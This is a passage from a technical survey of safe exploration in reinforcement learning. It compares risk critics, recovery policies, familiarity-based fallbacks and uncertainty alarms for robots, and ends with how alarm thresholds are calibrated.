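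The team compared *Recovery RL* with five earlier safe-learning methods and an unprotected learner on six simulated tasks. They also tested it on a surgical robot that used an overhead camera to bring its tool within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations over all of training. On this ratio, *Recovery RL* did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on the robot. The robot comparison included fewer competing methods and only three training runs per method. Nearly all the competing methods that used a critic received the same one, trained on the same data, so the advantage comes from how the system responds to the critic's warnings. The ratio doesn't show how many violations remained, and a method can raise it by succeeding more often without becoming any safer.

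The settings differed by task, and the table lists those for the version whose recovery policy is a plain neural network. "Reach" is the largest number of steps ahead at which a violation that is certain to happen still scores above the limit. It is calculated from the discount and the limit.

| Task | Violating states in the offline data | Risk discount | Limit | Reach | Violations with the recovery policy already in control |
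|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,163 of 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 83% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 3,466 of 20,000 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 5 steps | 72% |
| Object Extraction | 363 of 20,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps | 95% |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 896 of 20,000 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 55% |
| Surgical robot | 649 of 6,000 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 0% |

Although these critics have no fixed window, the discount and limit together give them a reach of only two to six steps, which is short for a method that is supposed to estimate long-term risk. That reach was enough for walls and blocks, but it would not be enough for the submarine that is slowly running out of oxygen.

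The last column separates failures of the detector from failures of the fallback. In Object Extraction, the critic had nearly always raised the alarm before a block fell, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the fall. The team finds this encouraging because a person could take over at the same alarm. However, some alarms may have come too late for anyone to help, and those also count as failures of the recovery policy. On the surgical robot, the learner was in control at every violation, so the critic had missed all of them. In that task, the critic estimated danger from small camera images after being trained on 649 examples of it.

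Removing the offline phase made performance in Object Extraction collapse. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after that phase hurt performance much less. The method still worked with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, but it got markedly worse with fewer than 1,000.

### Imagining the next few steps

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, replace the critic's single stored number with a short simulation inside a learned world model. Their robots have already learned a task from demonstrations and practise further to improve. To score a proposed action, the model compresses the current state into a list of numbers, predicts the state that would follow, asks the learner's own policy what it would do there, and repeats this for $H$ steps. At each imagined step, one part of the network estimates whether a violation occurs. The risk score adds these estimates up:

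$$C_H = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \hat{c}_i$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted violation signal at step $i$. The sum has no factor of $(1-c)$, so it can count one accident several times and is not strictly a probability. If it exceeds the limit, a recovery policy acts instead. People or scripts supplied demonstrations of how to back out of near-failures, from which this policy learned. Both the world model and the recovery policy stay fixed once online practice begins.

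Li and colleagues built four simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushes an object or kicks a ball. A failure is anything that would require a person to step in, such as a ball that rolls out of bounds or a collision with a fragile vase. Each robot practised for a million steps. On average, the full system had 43.6% fewer episodes with a failure than the same learner without protection.

They then swapped out one component at a time. In one variant, the critic from *Recovery RL* replaced the world model as the detector. In the other, the world model stayed but a planner replaced the recovery policy. The planner samples many action sequences, discards those the model rates as too risky, and carries out the remaining one with the highest predicted return.

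| Failure episodes in a million steps | Full system | With the *Recovery RL* critic | With a planner as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Soccer within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push around a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The difference is largest in soccer, where the ball keeps rolling after the robot has let go of it. Failures were 92% higher with the older critic and more than doubled with the planner. Li and colleagues suggest that planning has trouble with fast-changing scenes, whereas the recovery policy can copy demonstrated manoeuvres that a planner would be unlikely to discover. The vase task gives little support to either conclusion, because the full system's results varied by about 700 episodes from run to run. All the variants still failed hundreds or thousands of times,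 which is tolerable only in simulation.

On a real Franka robot arm, the team ran three similar tasks for 50 episodes each. In one, a person kept moving a decorative flower into the robot's way. The system reduced failures by 73.1% on average compared with the unprotected learner. Its final scores were higher in two tasks and slightly lower in the third (364 against 369, for pushing an object past a wall). Preparing each task took 30 to 60 minutes of steering the robot by hand, including time spent causing failures on purpose. The team didn't test the older critic on the real robot, so the evidence that imagining works better than a stored score comes only from the simulations.

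One benefit of this design is that imagined futures use the learner's current policy as soon as it changes, whereas stored scores are out of date until the critic is retrained. The world model itself doesn't have to change, because an action has the same effect on the environment whichever policy chose it. However, the model can't predict kinds of accidents missing from its training data, and it looks only $H$ steps ahead.

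### Why critics go wrong

A critic learns about danger from violations, but a good safety system produces few of them. In the Object Extraction data, fewer than 2% of the recorded states were violations, even though the team was trying to cause them. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference* shows what can happen with so few examples.

 

In the driving experiments of *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), a critic that received a signal only at the moment of a violation learned to give that moment a high score and every other moment a score near zero, even when the car was already dangerously close to other vehicles. In theory, the recursion should have carried the warning back to earlier steps. To fix this, the paper spreads the signal from each accident over the steps that led up to it before training the critic. The score then rose gradually as the car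 approached traffic, which gives a better early warning, but it can no longer be read directly as the probability of a crash.

Another remedy is to keep training on violations after they have become rare. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a critic that stores steps that led to a violation separately from safe steps, so that training can keep drawing on them. Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer served the same purpose. As with their fear model, oversampling violations inflates the scores. Suppose the data consist only of pulls from cell 1 of the table, one in ten of which sends the object over the edge. A critic trained on equal numbers of failed and successful pulls will estimate the risk of falling at 0.5 instead of 0.1.

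The second difficulty is that the risk the critic has to estimate changes as the learner's policy changes. At the table, the push from cell 2 had a risk of 0.60 while the learner moved at random. Once the learner chooses the pull nine times out of ten, the same push has a risk of 0.19 and should pass the limit of 0.2. A critic whose estimates still reflect the random policy will keep blocking it. The critic can also underestimate risk, if the learner finds more reward near the edge and starts taking more risks than the critic's estimates account for.

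Srinivasan and colleagues found that their critic overestimated risk when it learned from everything the agent had ever done. Even careful actions looked dangerous because the agent had followed them with reckless ones early in training, so they trained the critic on a smaller store of recent experience, gathered with the filter switched on. This conflicts with the advice to keep old accidents in the training data, but the conflict is partly avoidable. An old record of what an action did to the object remains accurate, and only the assumption about what the agent would do next becomes outdated. A critic can therefore keep the old step and use the current policy to choose the next action.

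Srinivasan and colleagues had to depart from their own theory, in which the critic estimates risk on the assumption that the filter will keep protecting the agent. Early in training, the critic predicted that nearly every action would fail and rejected most of the safe ones, so the researchers calculated its targets from the learner's unfiltered actions. Their critic therefore does not estimate exactly the risk of the system they ran.

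If a critic scores the mixed behaviour of learner and fallback, its risk estimates can depend on the same filter decisions they are used to make. In the table example, consider a limit of 0.15 instead of 0.2. If the filter allows the push from cell 2, the learner will keep returning to the edge, and the risk of the push is 0.16, which is over the limit, so the filter should block it. If the filter blocks the push, the object is better protected, and the risk of a single push falls to 0.10, so the filter should allow it. Neither decision is consistent with the risk that results from it, so the critic's estimate may keep oscillating however much data it has. A critic that scores only the fallback avoids this problem because its estimate does not depend on what the filter decides.

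Abrupt handovers also disturb learning. In a system that switched abruptly between the learner and a safe controller, Cao and colleagues saw training gradually diverge, with a large error in the critic network. They attribute this to the frequent interventions, which made the recorded data jump between the two controllers' behaviour and gave the network a function that was hard to fit.

Unfamiliar surroundings add errors that no choice of policy or discount can fix. Shithil and Liu tested an SQRL-type critic on their USB task, measuring how well it distinguished safe attempts from unsafe ones. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.50. The critic scored 0.70, but this fell to 0.58 with stray objects on the table and the cables rearranged.

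## Detecting risk early in learning

A neural network gives a risk score for any input, however unfamiliar. In the USB task, the older critic kept scoring every proposed action even when stray objects and rearranged cables made its scores unreliable. A score of 0.05 looks the same whether it is based on a thousand similar examples or none. The learner needs the detector most at the start of training, when the learner's actions are most erratic, but almost everything is still new to the detector then.

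The score leaves out epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data about a situation. More data would reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty due to chance in the environment. For example, a million tosses of an unknown coin show whether it is fair, but if it is, the next toss is still unpredictable.

"Early" can also mean early in a single attempt, while there is still time to act. A detector can be early in one sense but not the other. On Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues' fear model had seen many falls but still warned too late. An alarm that responds to anything unfamiliar will go off at the first step of the first attempt, which leaves plenty of time to act but gives no information about whether anything was about to go wrong.

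### Treating the unfamiliar as risky

An older algorithm, PI-SRL (policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning), needs no accident data because it never estimates the chance of an accident. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) assume that designers already have a baseline controller that does the task safely but not very well. This baseline is the fallback that takes over whenever the learner reaches a state unlike those in its memory.

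The memory consists of cases. Each case holds a state, an action to take there, and an estimate of the return that follows. In a new state $s$, the program measures the straight-line distance $d$ to every stored state $s_j$ and applies a simple rule:

$$\text{risk}(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s, s_j) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a known state, where the risk is 0, the learner takes the action stored with the nearest case, plus a small random change drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. In an unknown state, the baseline acts until the learner returns to a known state. García and Fernández set the threshold $\theta$ to the average distance the state moves in one step under the baseline, so choosing it requires no accidents either.

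Training starts with an empty memory, and the baseline chooses every action. Each time it acts, the program stores the state and the action so the learner can copy them later. After 40 to 50 attempts at parking a simulated car, the learner was handling nearly every step from memory.

Simply recording and copying the baseline did not work for a simulated helicopter. After 100 flights and 600,000 stored cases, the copy still crashed continually because its small errors added up and carried it into states for which it had no example. PI-SRL's copy flew safely with a memory limited to 49,735 cases. Whenever it drifted into an unknown state, the baseline took over, and PI-SRL stored an example of how to get back.

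Once the copy is good enough, the learner starts randomly changing its actions. It updates the memory only after attempts whose total reward comes within 5% of the best so far. It then replaces a stored action if the changed one turned out better than expected, and adds the actions the baseline took in unknown states.

García and Fernández tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks. In car parking, $\sigma = 0.0009$ caused no collisions but improved performance little. With $\sigma = 0.09$, the learner found a shorter route on the other side of an obstacle but collided an average of 79 times in 500 attempts. Larger values of $\sigma$ caused more collisions and lowered the reward. In another task, a helicopter had to hover in place in varying wind, and the baseline scored about −78,000 per flight. PI-SRL averaged about −36,000 over 5,000 flights without a crash. With a larger $\sigma$, it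 averaged about −15,000 but crashed a few times.

The third task was a business simulator, in which the learner set prices, advertising and other variables for a company competing with five others. Larger changes earned the most but bankrupted the company a few times, while moderate ones caused no bankruptcies. In pole balancing, bolder exploration also earned more reward and caused more failures. About half of the failures at the boldest useful setting came in the first third of training. Later, the known states contracted around the upright position, which left more room for error.

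For comparison, García and Fernández tested an earlier method that learns a risk function from accidents. It took about 3,000 flights to reduce helicopter crashes noticeably, and about 6,000 attempts to learn the risk in pole balancing. In the business simulator, there were never enough bankruptcies for it to learn from. These results are the best argument for a familiarity rule, which works from the first step. Plaut and colleagues later proved a guarantee for a rule of this kind.

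García and Fernández acknowledge that the rule cannot prevent every failure. If the known states border dangerous ones, a single exploratory step can cause an accident before the baseline can act. The baseline may also take over too late. For example, a helicopter that is already about to crash when it reaches an unknown state will still crash under the baseline.

The successor algorithm, PR-SRL, therefore brings the baseline in sooner. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2019) replaces the sudden switch with a probability that the baseline chooses the next action. This probability rises along an S-shaped curve as the learner moves further from its nearest stored state. The algorithm also shifts the curve towards the known states, so the baseline often acts before the learner reaches the boundary. A parameter $k$ sets how steep the curve is,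 and a large $k$ nearly restores the old on-off rule.

The shift makes a dangerous mistake, exploring in unknown states, less common and a harmless one, intervening in known states, more common. In a helicopter flight of 6,000 steps with $k = 12$, the learner explored in 122 unknown states on average without the shift and 47 with it, while the baseline intervened in 483 known states without the shift and 739 with it. For $k = 1$, 3 and 6, the shifted curve led to no crashes in 5,000 flights and no bankruptcies in 100 rounds of the business simulator, in ten repetitions of each experiment. With $k = 6$, the reward was about as high as PI-SRL's. With smaller values it was lower, and with $k = 12$ failures reappeared.

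These results depend on a safe baseline. When García and Fernández used one that sometimes crashed, PR-SRL crashed too, though less often than PI-SRL. The baseline also has to be a program, because a human teacher might have to answer a query every few seconds for hours. Tuning $k$ and $\sigma$ is also risky, because a team that raises either one to seek more reward may not learn that the value is too high until it causes an accident.

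The distance between states is a reasonable measure when a state consists of a dozen physical quantities and nearby states call for similar actions. It works poorly for camera images, because a change in lighting can alter every pixel while a crack in a glass alters only a few.

### Acting on the cautious end of a belief

PI-SRL treats a state as known after a single visit, and further visits make no difference. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) count visits instead. They also object that nearby states may not be equally safe, so they keep a separate record for each action in each state. Their learner can observe which states within a few steps are harmful, but it isn't told where its actions will lead.

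For each action in each state, the record holds one positive number $\alpha_j$ for every possible next state $j$. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a belief about unknown probabilities: it says how plausible each possible set of transition probabilities is. When the action leads to state $j$, the program adds 1 to $\alpha_j$, and that is the whole update. If $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the numbers, the belief about the probability $p_j$ of reaching state $j$ has

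$$\text{mean} = \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\alpha_j(\alpha_0 - \alpha_j)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0 + 1)}$$

The mean is the best single estimate of the risk, and the variance shows how far off it might be. Mitta and colleagues combine them into a cautious estimate:

$$\Phi = \text{mean} + \sqrt{\text{variance} \times \frac{C}{1-C}}$$

Here $C$ is the confidence the designers want. By Cantelli's inequality, a quantity with this mean and variance is at most $\Phi$ with probability at least $C$, whatever the shape of its distribution. The learner may take an action only if $\Phi$ is below the risk limit.

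Suppose a robot next to a pit considers a step along the edge that could land it on the path or in the pit. The robot begins with no information, so both numbers are 1. For $C = 0.9$, the square root is three times the standard deviation.

| Experience so far | $\alpha$ for path and pit | Mean risk | Standard deviation | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | above 1 |
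| 8 safe steps | 9 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 89 safe steps and 9 falls | 90 and 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 98 safe steps | 99 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The second and third rows have the same mean risk. With a limit of 0.2, a detector that used only the mean would allow the step in both cases. A detector that uses the cautious estimate blocks it after eight safe steps, because eight observations provide little evidence, and allows it after 98 observations, even though nine of them were falls.

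For risk over several steps, the program works backwards from the harmful states it can see, assuming that after the proposed action the learner will always choose the action it believes is safest. It approximates the variance from how strongly the total risk depends on each uncertain probability. The required confidence $C$ falls as the learner revisits a state, so the learner gradually takes more risks there. If no action passes the test, there is no separate fallback, and the learner takes the action with the lowest mean risk.

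Mitta and colleagues tested this on a grid of 400 cells with a narrow, slippery bridge between dangerous areas. The learner could move in four directions or stay put, and it could see two steps ahead. One move in 25 went in a random direction. The researchers varied the starting numbers, known as the prior. The uninformed prior had 1 for every next state. The weak prior had 12 for the intended next state and 1 for the others, and the strong prior had 96 and 1, which matched the true probabilities. The table gives averages over ten learners.

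| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0.33 | 500 | 404 | 54 |
| Uninformed | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506 | 418 |
| Weak | 0.33 | 500 | 424 | 32 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 500 | 385 | 0.5 |
| Strong | 0.01 | 500 | 407 | 14 |
| Strong | 0.0033 | 500 | 421 | 1 |
| Ordinary learner with no risk estimate | none | 1,500 | 415 | 991 |

With the uninformed prior, the stricter limit raised the failure rate from 11% of episodes to 28%. When the learner first saw a dangerous cell, it could not yet tell the actions apart. It judged them all to be riskier than 1%, so the limit did not help it choose, and it picked one at random. If it stayed put and nothing went wrong, staying put then looked like the safest action. The learner chose that action on every later visit and stood next to the danger until it slipped in.

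With the limit at 0.01, the weak prior was safer than the accurate one. Under the weak prior, the estimated chance of slipping in any particular direction was 6.25%, when the true chance was 1%, so the learner stayed one cell farther from the danger. Overestimating the chance of slipping can also make results worse. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the same prior and limit produced only 18 crossings in 500 episodes, with 15 failures.

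Separate records limit the method to small problems. The learner can take a thousand steps beside one pit and learn nothing about the next, where it starts again from the prior. The largest test was a Pacman maze with about 4,000 states. With an uninformed prior and a three-step look-ahead, the learner took 275 games to reach a 75% success rate and lost 68 of them. An ordinary learner lost all 1,500 of its games. Mitta and colleagues prove that the risk estimates converge to the true risks, but the proof assumes that the learner tries every reachable action infinitely often, which a cautious learner avoids doing.

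### Learning safety before the task

A team with a simulator can train the detector there first, so that it makes its early mistakes in simulation. SQRL does this with a single policy, which learns an easier task before the real one. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) uses two policies. The first learns only to stay safe, with no goal to reach. The second then learns to reach goals from scratch, with the trained safety policy as its fallback. The paper compares this to hiking, where someone who knows how to keep their balance can explore unknown terrain at little risk because balance works the same way everywhere.

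The two simulated test tasks are moving a cart to requested positions while balancing a pole on it, and flying a drone to requested points. Doing nothing is unsafe in both tasks, because the pole falls or the drone leaves its permitted range. The safety policy trained for 2 million steps on the cart and 2.5 million on the drone, from starting points throughout the permitted range. The goal policy then trained for 500,000 steps on the cart and 1 million on the drone.

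The alarm depends on how quickly the safety policy could bring the system back to a calm state, such as an upright and nearly motionless pole. The critics predict a range of possible recovery times, and the alarm uses the average of the longest 10%. In the version that worked best for the cart, a second set of critics predicts how close the system will come to its limits during recovery, and the alarm also goes off if that margin is too small.

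The protected learner made at most 27 mistakes in any of its 12 cart runs and at most seven in any of its nine drone runs, and in some runs it made none. An ordinary learner made far more mistakes on both tasks, but on the cart it reached 98% of its goals, compared with 70% for the protected learner. This was partly because the safety policy kept the cart away from some goals near the end of the track. On the drone, the two learners reached nearly the same share of their goals.

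Most of the variation between runs came from pretraining. One of the four cart safety policies allowed no mistakes in any of its three runs, while another allowed more than 25. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found that the safety policy was in control during every cart failure, so the alarm had come too late. In a typical case, the separately trained critics disagreed strongly just before the failure, which suggests that they had little training on such states.

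The range of predicted outcomes describes how much results could vary by chance, and a critic with too little training can get the whole range wrong. Averaging the worst 10% of those outcomes gives no protection against this error. Pretraining reduces the shortage of data but leaves gaps, so the detector still needs a way to identify situations that fall in those gaps. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest using disagreement between the critics as an additional reason to switch.

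### SEVI: one network for risk and uncertainty

Comparing several critics takes several networks. Shithil and Liu's system, SEVI (safe evidential real-world reinforcement learning), gets both a risk score and an estimate of its own ignorance from a single pass through one network. Its training target is the same future-violation score as an ordinary safety critic's, converted to log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{y}{1-y}$, where $y$ is the score. The network outputs four numbers for each proposed action. The first, $m$, is its estimate of $z$, which the program converts back into a risk between 0 and 1. The other three, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, describe how well the data support that estimate:

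$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

The number $\nu$ works roughly like a count of the observations behind $m$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 3$, the uncertainty is 0.5 for $\nu = 1$ and 0.05 for $\nu = 10$. During training, a penalty of $|z - m|(2\nu + \alpha)$ discourages the network from assigning strong evidence to an inaccurate estimate.

Unlike the counts in a Dirichlet record, $\nu$ is a prediction, so it can be large even for an input that differs from the training data. Shithil and Liu checked this at a spot where the connector gets stuck between two ports. They trained the critic on 20, 100 or 200 recorded failures there and tested it on 50 others. The uncertainty fell consistently as the number of training examples grew.

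Averaging log-odds also makes the risk score hard to interpret as a probability. If one in ten identical situations ends in an immediate violation and the rest are as safe as the scale allows, the average log-odds correspond to a risk of about 2.5%. The alarm thresholds therefore come from held-out successes and failures.

A recovery policy replaces the proposed action if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. The policy learned beforehand from recordings of people steering the arm away from near-failures, 200 for the USB task and 150 for each simulated task. The learner regains control as soon as its proposed actions fall below both thresholds. For the USB task, the risk discount is 0.99 and the risk threshold is 0.65, so a violation certain to happen within 42 steps, or about four seconds, triggers the recovery policy. The equivalent range for the critics in *Recovery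 RL* was two to six steps.

Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on two simulated tasks and on the real USB task. In Block Plucking, the arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top one stays supported. In Transport Nut, it carries a nut to a peg. They trained each method five times in simulation and in three sessions of three hours each on the real arm. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run and, after a slash, the success rate of the final policy. All the methods with a critic used the same recovery policy.

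| Method | Block Plucking | Transport Nut | USB insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 270 / 0.67 | 450 / 0.52 | 56 / 0.71 |
| SQRL-type critic | 220 / 0.75 | 358 / 0.61 | 35 / 0.68 |
| SEVI, risk alarm only | 234 / 0.77 | 360 / 0.63 | 32 / 0.66 |
| SEVI, both alarms | 154 / 0.81 | 310 / 0.67 | 15 / 0.83 |

On the real arm, SEVI had 15 unsafe events per session and its final policy succeeded in 83% of attempts, compared with 35 events and 68% for the older critic. With only the risk alarm, SEVI did about as well as the older critic, so the gain comes from adding the uncertainty alarm. Across the three tasks, using both alarms led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using the risk alarm alone and 31.1% fewer than using the uncertainty alarm alone.

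Shithil and Liu's comparison does not include training with an ensemble as the alarm, though it might have prevented many of the same accidents. The ensemble, five separately trained critics whose disagreement measures uncertainty, was the second-best predictor of unsafe USB attempts, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 against SEVI's 0.84. With stray objects and rearranged cables, the ensemble scored 0.64 and SEVI 0.74. Shithil and Liu emphasise that SEVI is faster, at 2.6 milliseconds per decision compared with 8.2, but the arm makes only ten decisions a second, so either is fast enough.

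SEVI also raised its first alarm earlier in an attempt, which Shithil and Liu measure by dividing the alarm's step by the maximum length of an attempt.

| Critic | Block Plucking | USB insertion |
|---|---|---|
| SEVI | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| SQRL-type | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Ensemble | 0.53 | 0.37 |

On the USB task, where an attempt lasts up to 12 seconds, SEVI raises the alarm about a quarter of a second earlier than the SQRL-type critic, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. In Block Plucking, the difference is about half a second. The alarm times are measured from the start of the attempt, so they do not show how long before the failure the alarm came. An alarm after three seconds is useful if the connector jams after eight, but not if it has already jammed. The measure also favours a detector that raises alarms quickly for any reason.

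SEVI did worst on the Transport Nut task, where its critic reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75 in familiar conditions. When Shithil and Liu moved the nut and the peg, the accuracy fell to 0.65, and the critic missed 52% of the unsafe attempts. During training, SEVI still had 310 unsafe events per run, only 13.4% fewer than with the older critic. Shithil and Liu attribute the difficulty to the variety of possible failures, which can happen while the arm is grasping the nut, carrying it or fitting it onto the peg.

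### Harmless novelty and familiar danger

An uncertainty alarm also blocks unfamiliar actions that are harmless. In PR-SRL, the shift that protected the helicopter also gave the baseline control for 739 steps per flight in which the learner already knew what to do, and the most cautious settings reduced reward. Blocking can also keep an action unfamiliar, because a learner that is never allowed to try it gathers no data about it. PI-SRL partly avoids this by storing what the baseline does in unknown states, which then become known. But the memory holds only the baseline's mediocre action for those states, and the learner has to improve on it by small changes.

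Familiar states can be dangerous too. For example, after 200 recorded failures in which the connector got stuck in the gap between the two ports, the uncertainty of SEVI's critic about that spot had fallen. An alarm based only on unfamiliarity would become less likely to stop the arm there with each failure, and only the risk alarm could offset this. PI-SRL has no risk alarm, and García and Fernández suggest adding a way to detect known states that can lead straight to an error.

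A change in how actions work is harder to detect, because the states may look the same as before. García and Fernández tripled the random disturbance of the steering in the parking task after the learner had built up its memory, and set $\sigma$ to zero so that the learner did not explore. The car had previously parked without a collision, but now it hit the walls repeatedly. A critic trained before such a change could give outdated estimates of low risk and low uncertainty for a familiar-looking state.

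## Setting and testing the alarm

A risk detector produces a score, and the designers have to choose the score at which the learner must hand over. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines two risks for a monitor. The false-alarm risk is the probability that it raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence, and the missed-detection risk is the probability that it raises none during an unsafe one. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer unsafe attempts but interrupts more safe ones.

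A single alarm interrupts an attempt, so the chance of a false interruption grows with the number of steps. If a detector raises a false alarm on one safe step in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 11% of safe 120-step attempts. Designers therefore have to measure false alarms per attempt as well as per step.

### Weighing harm against the cost of a handover

Suppose a violation costs $L$ and a handover costs $K$, both in the same unit, such as minutes of a person's time. The handover cost includes any reset and the practice the learner loses. Let $h$ be the probability of a violation if the learner carries on, and $h_f$ the probability if the fallback takes over. Carrying on then has an expected cost of $hL$, and handing over has an expected cost of $K + h_f L$. Handing over is cheaper when

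$$(h - h_f)\,L > K$$

With a reliable fallback, $h_f$ is close to zero, and the learner should hand over when the probability of harm times the resulting loss, $L$, exceeds the loss from a handover, $K$, which gives a threshold of $K/L$. If a broken glass wastes 50 minutes and a handover takes one, the learner should hand over when the risk exceeds 2%. If the fallback prevents only half of the breakages, the threshold rises to 4% because each handover achieves less, and if it prevents none, the learner should never hand over.

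The rule assumes that the agent must hand over now or not at all. If the fallback could still save the glass three steps later, waiting does little harm and gives the detector more evidence. The rule also needs a true probability of harm, but a safety critic with a risk discount below 1 understates distant harm. For some harms, such as an injury to a person, designers may refuse to put a number on how bad the harm is, but they can set a limit on its probability instead.

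### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attempts would end in a violation. On the USB task, Shithil and Liu's detector correctly classified 82% of unsafe attempts and 86% of safe ones in familiar conditions. With stray objects and rearranged cables, the rates were 57% and 91%. The following numbers come from applying these rates to the 1,000 attempts.

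| | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe attempts caught | 16 | 11 |
| Unsafe attempts missed | 4 | 9 |
| False alarms | 137 | 88 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 89% | 89% |

Safe attempts outnumber unsafe ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more alarms than a high detection rate among the unsafe ones. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula for precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

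$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{(1-p)\,F}{p\,D}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of attempts that are unsafe, $D$ is the share of unsafe attempts that trigger an alarm, and $F$ is the share of safe attempts that trigger one. In familiar conditions, half the alarms would be correct if the detector wrongly flagged 1.7% of safe attempts instead of 14%.

Nine false alarms in ten may still be acceptable. In both columns, the system makes about nine handovers for each unsafe attempt it catches, so the alarm is worth using if a violation is worse than nine handovers and the fallback works. However, people may stop responding to alarms, which the same paper calls alarm fatigue. Precision also doesn't reflect the effect of the changed conditions. The detector misses more than twice as many unsafe attempts under them, but the proportion of false alarms stays the same.

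The proportion of alarms that are correct falls as the learner improves. Early in training, perhaps 300 of 1,000 attempts are unsafe, and 72% of the same detector's alarms in familiar conditions would be correct. Once only 20 of 1,000 attempts are unsafe, that falls to 11%, even though the detector has not changed. A threshold that suits early training may therefore be too sensitive later.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms a system can afford. They studied vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. From records of simulated attempts, they worked out what it would cost if every alarm stopped the robot, reset the scene and started a new attempt. The highest affordable false-alarm rate among attempts that would have succeeded is

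$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{K}$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, $d$ is the share of those failures that trigger an alarm, $c$ is the cost of one step, and $T_f - t_d$ is the number of steps saved by stopping early. $K$ is the extra cost of stopping an attempt that would have succeeded.

One of their monitors raised an alarm when the robot's hand had hardly moved for a while. The robot failed in 13.7% of attempts, the monitor caught 88% of those failures, and stopping at the alarm would have saved 87 steps on average. Those steps were equivalent to 0.09 resets, while a false alarm used the equivalent of about 1.24. The formula gives a break-even false-alarm rate of 1.01%, but the monitor's rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms would have used the equivalent of 0.08 more resets per completed task than never intervening. Even for a detector that recognised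 every failure at the first step, the break-even rate would have been only about 3%.

These failures wasted time but broke nothing, so preventing them was worth little. If every failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and every correct alarm prevented that damage, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate by the same calculation would be about 11%, and the monitor would be worth using. A monitor is also more useful when the policy fails more often. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened the policy so that it failed in at least a third of attempts, a learned monitor beat never intervening in three of six tests. A learner early in training resembles that weakened policy more than the strong one.

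### Calibrating on recorded attempts

The direct way to set a threshold is to score recorded attempts that the detector did not train on, count the misses and false alarms at each possible threshold, and pick the one where they do the least total harm. Shithil and Liu calibrated both of their thresholds on 50 successful and 50 failed attempts, and kept them fixed during online learning. Moving both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate on the USB task by less than 5%. They do not report the effect on unsafe events, which matters more for an alarm. With only 50 failures, an estimated detection rate of 82% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

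An equal mix of successes and failures also inflates the estimated probability of failure, as it did for the fear model. Designers can correct for this by multiplying the estimated odds of failure by the real ratio of failures to successes. If 20 in 1,000 attempts fail, an estimate of 50% becomes about 2%.

A detector can also rank attempts well and still give poor probabilities. On the familiar USB task, the uncertainty estimates from SEVI and the ensemble of critics ranked attempts about equally well, but the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 0.07 for SEVI and 0.38 for the ensemble. The ensemble's scores could still be used with a threshold chosen by counting errors, but not with the cost rule, which needs probabilities.

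Recorded failures are often scarce. Conformal calibration needs only successful attempts:

1. Run the policy until it has succeeded $N$ times, and record the highest risk score in each success.
2. Choose the acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$.
3. Sort the $N$ peak scores from low to high and take the one at position $(N+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses $N = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, which sets the threshold at the highest of the 19 peaks. If the next successful attempt comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most 1 in 20. The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the attempts carries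 no information.

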